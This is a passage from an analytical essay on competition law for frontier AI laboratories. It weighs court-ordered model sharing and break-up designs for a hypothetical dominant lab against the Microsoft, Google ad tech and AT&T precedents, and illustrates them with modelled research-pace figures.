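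For this reason, ordering Lab A to sell access to its model seems much better than ordering it to hand over the weights. Lab A would keep the model on its own computers and could block dangerous requests. But to find them, it would have to examine Lab B's requests, which would reveal Lab B's research. An independent monitor could examine them instead, if both labs trusted it. Lab A might also exaggerate the danger to avoid sharing, so a court should ask whether Lab A gives its own staff or favoured customers the same access with fewer precautions.

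### Courts as regulators

Under *Trinko*, judges should also not impose a duty to deal that they cannot "explain or adequately and reasonably supervise". Mehta quoted this warning at the start of a 95-page opinion explaining a 35-page judgment, and the two sides have repeatedly gone back to him since. An order to share Lab A's research model could be harder to supervise. Google's search index does the same job from year to year, but Lab A might replace its model several times during a six-year order, and each replacement could start new arguments about price, speed and safety.

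Supporters can answer that judges need not do this work themselves. A permanent regulator like the one Narechania and Sitaraman want could employ engineers and deal with each new model without another trial. The technical committee in the Google case is a temporary version of such a regulator.

Finding the staff would be harder in AI. Members of Google's committee may not work for Google's competitors while they serve or for a year afterwards without the court's approval, and the list of competitors proposed in August includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The rule protects confidential information, but under a similar one for Lab A, experts who served would be unable to work for most of the companies that want to hire them until a year after they left.

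## Dividing the leading laboratory

A judge who orders Lab A to share its models has to supervise the sharing for years. A break-up looks simpler, because two companies with different owners have their own reasons to compete. But a break-up is the hardest remedy to win in an American court, and a company that became dominant through its research has an especially good defence.

### The Microsoft order and its reversal

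The best-known modern break-up order came in *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2000), when Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson of the US District Court for the District of Columbia told Microsoft to separate Windows from its applications, such as Office. He thought milder rules would fail because Microsoft still denied breaking the law and had, in his view, only pretended to obey an earlier injunction. He added that the government had won the case and "for that reason alone" had some claim to the remedy it wanted.

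Microsoft had four months to propose a plan for the split, and would then have had a year to carry it out, starting after any delay for appeals. It could give its shareholders stock in the new company, so it did not need a buyer. The two companies would not have been allowed to merge again, share directors or offer each other better terms than they offered outsiders. The applications company would have owned the code that both businesses used, and the Windows company would have received a permanent free licence to it.

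The economists Robert Litan, Roger Noll, William Nordhaus and F. M. Scherer had asked Jackson to go further and create three Windows companies, each with its own copy of the code. Their proposal is the nearest precedent for giving two successor labs the same AI model.

In *United States v. Microsoft Corp.* (2001), the D.C. Circuit cancelled the break-up order before Microsoft had to carry it out. Judge Jackson had refused to hear evidence on remedies and had not properly explained how the split would restore competition, and the appeals court had overturned some of the violations he relied on. He had also given secret interviews to reporters. In one, he explained the break-up with a story about a trainer who hits a mule with a plank to get its attention. The appeals court thought the interviews made him look biased and sent the case to another judge.

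The ruling's treatment of causation matters most for Lab A. The court applied a lenient standard for proving a violation, but it required clearer proof for a break-up that Microsoft's conduct had created or preserved its monopoly. A break-up is meant to end the monopoly, so if Microsoft would have dominated anyway, the order would take away something it had won lawfully. Jackson had not found that Microsoft would have lost its position if it had behaved properly. In a later opinion in the case, Chief Judge Ginsburg recalled that the 2001 ruling required a remedy "tailored to fit the wrong". The Justice Department stopped seeking a break-up in September 2001.

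The appeals court also noted that most earlier break-ups had undone mergers. It quoted Judge Wyzanski, who had refused to divide United Shoe in 1953 because the company had one factory, one laboratory and one workforce. Lab A could make the same argument about its staff and data centres, but not about its models, because anyone with access can copy them.

### When research caused the dominance

The original Lab A has broken no law, so an American court could not divide it. If it had unlawful chip contracts, the court would have to determine how much of its dominance came from them. In the earlier example, Lab A's lead after two years was just under 32 months with exclusive contracts and 27 months without them. It would probably have dominated either way, so a judge following *Microsoft* would end the contracts without dividing the company.

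The government would have a better case if the contracts had delayed Lab B's own automation, as in the example where the gap settled at 12 months instead of six. If an expert could show that customers would have accepted a model six months behind but not one 12 months behind, the contracts would explain the monopoly. The dispute over how much of the lead came from chips rather than research would therefore matter more in deciding the remedy than in proving the violation.

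Causation is easiest to show if Lab A became dominant by buying Lab B, since a court can separate the two labs again. Even then, the merged lab might have spent two years training new models with both teams' methods, and nobody could tell which parts came from Lab B. The court would probably have to let each company keep a copy of those models.

British and German authorities can order a sale without proof of fault, which avoids the question of causation. But they would still have to find a workable way to divide the laboratory.

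### Google's advertising technology

The most recent American attempt at a break-up concerned Google's software for selling advertising space on websites. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally tied its advertising exchange, AdX, to DFP, the tool publishers use to manage their space. The Justice Department and a group of states asked her to make Google give up both.

She refused to order a break-up on September 2, 2026, a year after Judge Mehta had refused to order the sale of Google's Chrome browser in the search case. In her opinion, unsealed two weeks later, she called a break-up "neither realistic nor needed" (quoted in Kirkwood, 2026, *Can the EU Still Break Up Google?*). By Law360's count, the agencies had now failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up a large technology company, including the case against Meta.

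Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, disputes most of Judge Brinkema's reasons for rejecting a break-up. Brinkema thought that a break-up would be too complex, that rules on data and compatibility would achieve the same result, and that courts do not use break-ups to punish tying. She also faulted the government for not having a buyer ready. Montoya answers that interested companies had testified but could not promise to buy AdX before examining it. According to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*, Brinkema also worried that "imminent industry disruptions caused by AI" could overtake a long break-up.

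Google must instead make AdX and DFP work with Prebid, an open-source bidding system, and stop favouring its own tools when it bids for advertising space. It must also give publishers more data. The rules last six years, not the 15 that the government wanted.

The US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Again Wins Substantial Relief Against Google* (2026) emphasizes that Brinkema rejected Google's argument that a remedy should not aim to end a monopoly. Rijo (2026), in *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*, reported a 30-day deadline for the final judgment. In mid-September the department had not ruled out an appeal over the break-up, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

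Supporters of break-ups think the courts have become too timid. Vaheesan (2026) works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government, and points out in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that in 1961 the Supreme Court called divestiture "drastic" but also the "most effective" antitrust remedy. The Court was deciding what du Pont should do with its General Motors shares. Du Pont could sell them without dividing a factory or a research team, so the remark is weaker support for splitting a company like Google or Lab A.

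Unlike Brinkema, the European Commission says that only the sale of part of Google's services would fix the same conduct (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*). But the tight integration of Google's systems, which was part of Brinkema's reasoning, would be a practical problem for the Commission too.

Lab A could also make Brinkema's point about integration, since its agents, training code and models work together. The lack of a buyer would matter less, because Lab A could give its shareholders stock in the new company, as Jackson's order allowed. Lab A would be less convincing if it argued that AI might overtake the remedy, because if its own research keeps changing the market, those changes may only strengthen its position.

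### Two labs with the same models

Suppose a court or authority divides Lab A at the end of the second year, when it leads Lab B by 27 months of work at the old pace and moves twice as fast. Each successor gets a copy of the models, the training code and the data. Both also get the AI agents, which are running instances of the models, but the people and the chips have to be split.

Dividing Lab A would give customers two sellers of the best model from the first day. No other remedy could do this so quickly, except perhaps handing the weights to Lab B. But each successor would do research more slowly than an undivided Lab A. If pace rises with the square root of computing power, a successor with half the chips would work at about 1.4 times the old pace and make 17 months of progress in the next year, compared with 24 for an undivided Lab A. If pace is proportional to computing power, each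 successor would make only 12 months of progress.

The true loss could be smaller, because the two successor labs might try different ideas and copy each other's successes. It could also be larger for the biggest training runs, because a run that takes three months on all of Lab A's chips would take six on half of them. The labs could take turns using the whole data centre, but they would then have to coordinate their plans, which would undermine the point of separating them.

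People are harder to divide than chips because a court can't make a researcher work for the weaker successor. Merger orders often bar a seller from luring back the staff who leave with a business, usually for a year or two, and a similar rule could help here. Anthropic's history is some evidence that a group of researchers can succeed without their former lab's models. Former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021, and five years later it was competing for first place. As AI agents take over more of the research, staff should matter less and chips more, which would make a lab easier to divide.

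It also matters when the successors copy the models. Jackson's order divided the rights to code that both Microsoft businesses were using on April 27, 2000, well before any split could have happened. If one successor received only the models that existed when the court ruled, and the split took another year, it would start 24 months of progress behind the other. An order for Lab A would have to cover everything the lab develops up to the day it splits. Until then, its managers would have a reason to put the best people and ideas into the half they expected to run.

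One successor could still pull ahead. If it ends up with 55% of the chips, it works at 1.48 times the old pace and the other at 1.34 times, so its lead grows by about 0.14 months of progress each month. If the other makes up a tenth of the gap each month through hiring and copying, the gap stops growing at 1.4 months. Knowledge is likely to spread this way at first, because the two staffs would be former colleagues who know the same methods.

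But in automated research, a better model also makes its owner faster. Suppose each month of lead adds *c* to the leader's speed, and the twin picks up a share *s* of the gap each month. The gap then settles at

0.14 / (*s* − *c*)

if *c* is smaller than *s*, and otherwise grows without limit. With *s* at 0.1 and *c* at 0.05, it settles at 2.8 months. With *c* at 0.12, it is only about two months after a year but 16 months after five years. Nobody has measured *c*, and the early figures would look similar in both cases. An authority would therefore do well to keep the power to review the division of chips for several years.

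### Research and products

Another design would put Lab A's models and researchers in one company and its chatbot, coding tool and other products in another. This resembles Jackson's plan for Microsoft. An applications company that no longer owned Windows would have had more reason to write programs for competing systems. Similarly, the new product company could use Lab B's cheaper models for easy tasks, which would give Lab B customers and income.

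An order could also require the research company to offer outsiders any model it offered the product company, on the same terms. A maker of coding tools would then not have to fear that its supplier would cut it off to help a competing tool. But the research company would still own the only copy of the best model and could still keep it for its own researchers. The separation would not slow its research unless it reduced the company's income.

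Customers might pay more after a split. In the earlier pricing example, Lab A charges $7, serves 5 million people and earns $25 million. If many product companies compete, the research company can charge them $7 and customers pay about the same as before. If only one product company can use the model well, it adds its own profit margin to the research company's $7 and charges customers $9.50, so only 2.5 million people buy. The two companies together earn $18.75 million, leaving both customers and owners worse off.

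### A lab and its source of computing power

Suppose that Lab A, instead of renting its chips, belongs to a cloud company with four million of them. The company gives three million to Lab A and rents one million to Lab B. After Lab A is separated from the company, the two labs bid for chips on equal terms and get two million each. By the same square-root rule, Lab A's pace falls from 2 to about 1.6, and Lab B's rises from 1 to about 1.4. The lead still grows, but by only 0.2 months each month.

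Of the three designs, only this one makes Lab B faster. It works only if Lab B can afford the chips, and a much richer Lab A might outbid it. The cloud company could also sign a long contract that gave Lab A the same chips as before. An order would need to restrict such contracts, much as Jackson barred special terms between the two Microsoft companies.

This remedy could also weaken the companies best able to catch a leader. If an authority had separated Google's AI lab from the company's chips and search profits in the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI might have faced one fewer serious competitor that autumn.

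The table assumes the same starting lead of 27 months in every case and applies the square-root rule.

| Division | Lead over Lab B a year later | Best lab's progress that year | Sellers of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 months | 24 months | One |
| Two labs with the same models | 32 months | 17 months | Two |
| Research and products | 39 months | 24 months | One |
| Lab and cloud owner | About 30 months | About 20 months | One |

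None of these divisions reduces the lead over Lab B during the first year. Splitting the lab into two copies would give customers a second seller of the best model but wouldn't help Lab B. Lab B would benefit if the lab were separated from the cloud owner, though customers would still have only one source for the best model. An authority could do both, but frontier research would then slow further.

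### Innovation after the AT&T break-up

The government had accused AT&T of using its control of local telephone networks to hold back competitors in long-distance service and equipment. William Baxter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, dropped the case against IBM on the same day AT&T settled. *Antitrust Divestiture in Network Industries* (2001) takes a lesson from Baxter that proving a violation doesn't mean the government will find a good remedy.

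On January 1, 1984, AT&T's local telephone businesses became seven independent regional companies. AT&T kept its long-distance service, its factories and most of Bell Labs. The settlement required the regional companies to connect every long-distance carrier on equal terms and barred them from making equipment. They had to buy their equipment, and they no longer had an owner that wanted them to buy it from AT&T.

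Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared patents before and after the split, using other technologies as a control. They found that patenting related to telecommunications by American inventors rose by 19%, and that companies outside the Bell System accounted for the increase. The free licences of 1956 had produced no such increase within telecommunications, which suggests that access to a leader's inventions helps competitors more when they can also reach its customers.

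Competition in long-distance service also grew, and AT&T's share of revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to about 55% ten years later. But the break-up may not be the only cause of these changes, because it came with the rules on equal connections and electronics was changing quickly. Patents are also an imperfect measure of innovation, and would be a worse one for AI labs that keep their methods secret.

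The AT&T case supports separating a lab from its cloud owner more than it supports creating two copies of the lab. The breakup left most of AT&T's research organisation intact and removed AT&T's control over something competitors needed. The comparison is much weaker if Lab A's advantage lies in the research itself.

The regional companies also recombined, and by the end of 2006 the new AT&T and Verizon together owned six of the seven. An authority could use merger control to stop Lab A's successors from merging again, but not to stop one from outgrowing the other.

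### Van Loo's defence of break-ups

Rory Van Loo's *In Defense of Breakups* (2020) argues that judges and scholars exaggerate the difficulty of dividing a company. They often compare it to unscrambling eggs and point to old cases that went badly. Van Loo replies that companies regularly divide themselves for business reasons, and that competition agencies already supervise sales of businesses when they approve mergers with conditions.

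Hewlett-Packard, for example, announced in October 2014 that it would split in two and completed the split in November 2015. The FTC's 2017 study of its merger remedies also partly supports Van Loo. All the remedies that gave the buyer an ongoing business succeeded, compared with about 70% of those that gave it only selected assets. Lab A's product business might qualify as an ongoing business, but half of its research staff and chips would be more like selected assets.

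A company that divides itself also chooses a split it expects to benefit from, and its managers want both halves to work, whereas Lab A's managers would be carrying out an order they opposed. But Van Loo's argument answers the claim that a break-up is impossible well. It is less helpful on whether a break-up would improve AI research. That depends mainly on how much the labs lose by working with fewer chips.

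### Competing teams inside one company

A government might try to keep Lab A's scale and still get some rivalry by making two teams within the company compete. Crane doubts this idea, and the example of Lab A shows one reason why. If the two teams set their own prices and competition cut the price from $7 to $4, they would serve 8 million people but earn $16 million between them instead of $25 million. Their common owner would gain $9 million by stopping the competition, and under *Copperweld* an understanding between the teams would not count as an unlawful agreement.

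A court could forbid the teams to coordinate, but they would still answer to the same board. If one team fell behind, the board would probably move that team's chips and best people to the other. Google had two separate AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, until it merged them in April 2023 to pool their talent and computing power. A court could prohibit a merger like that, but it would then have to decide how many chips each team should get, and review that decision whenever one team had a more promising idea.
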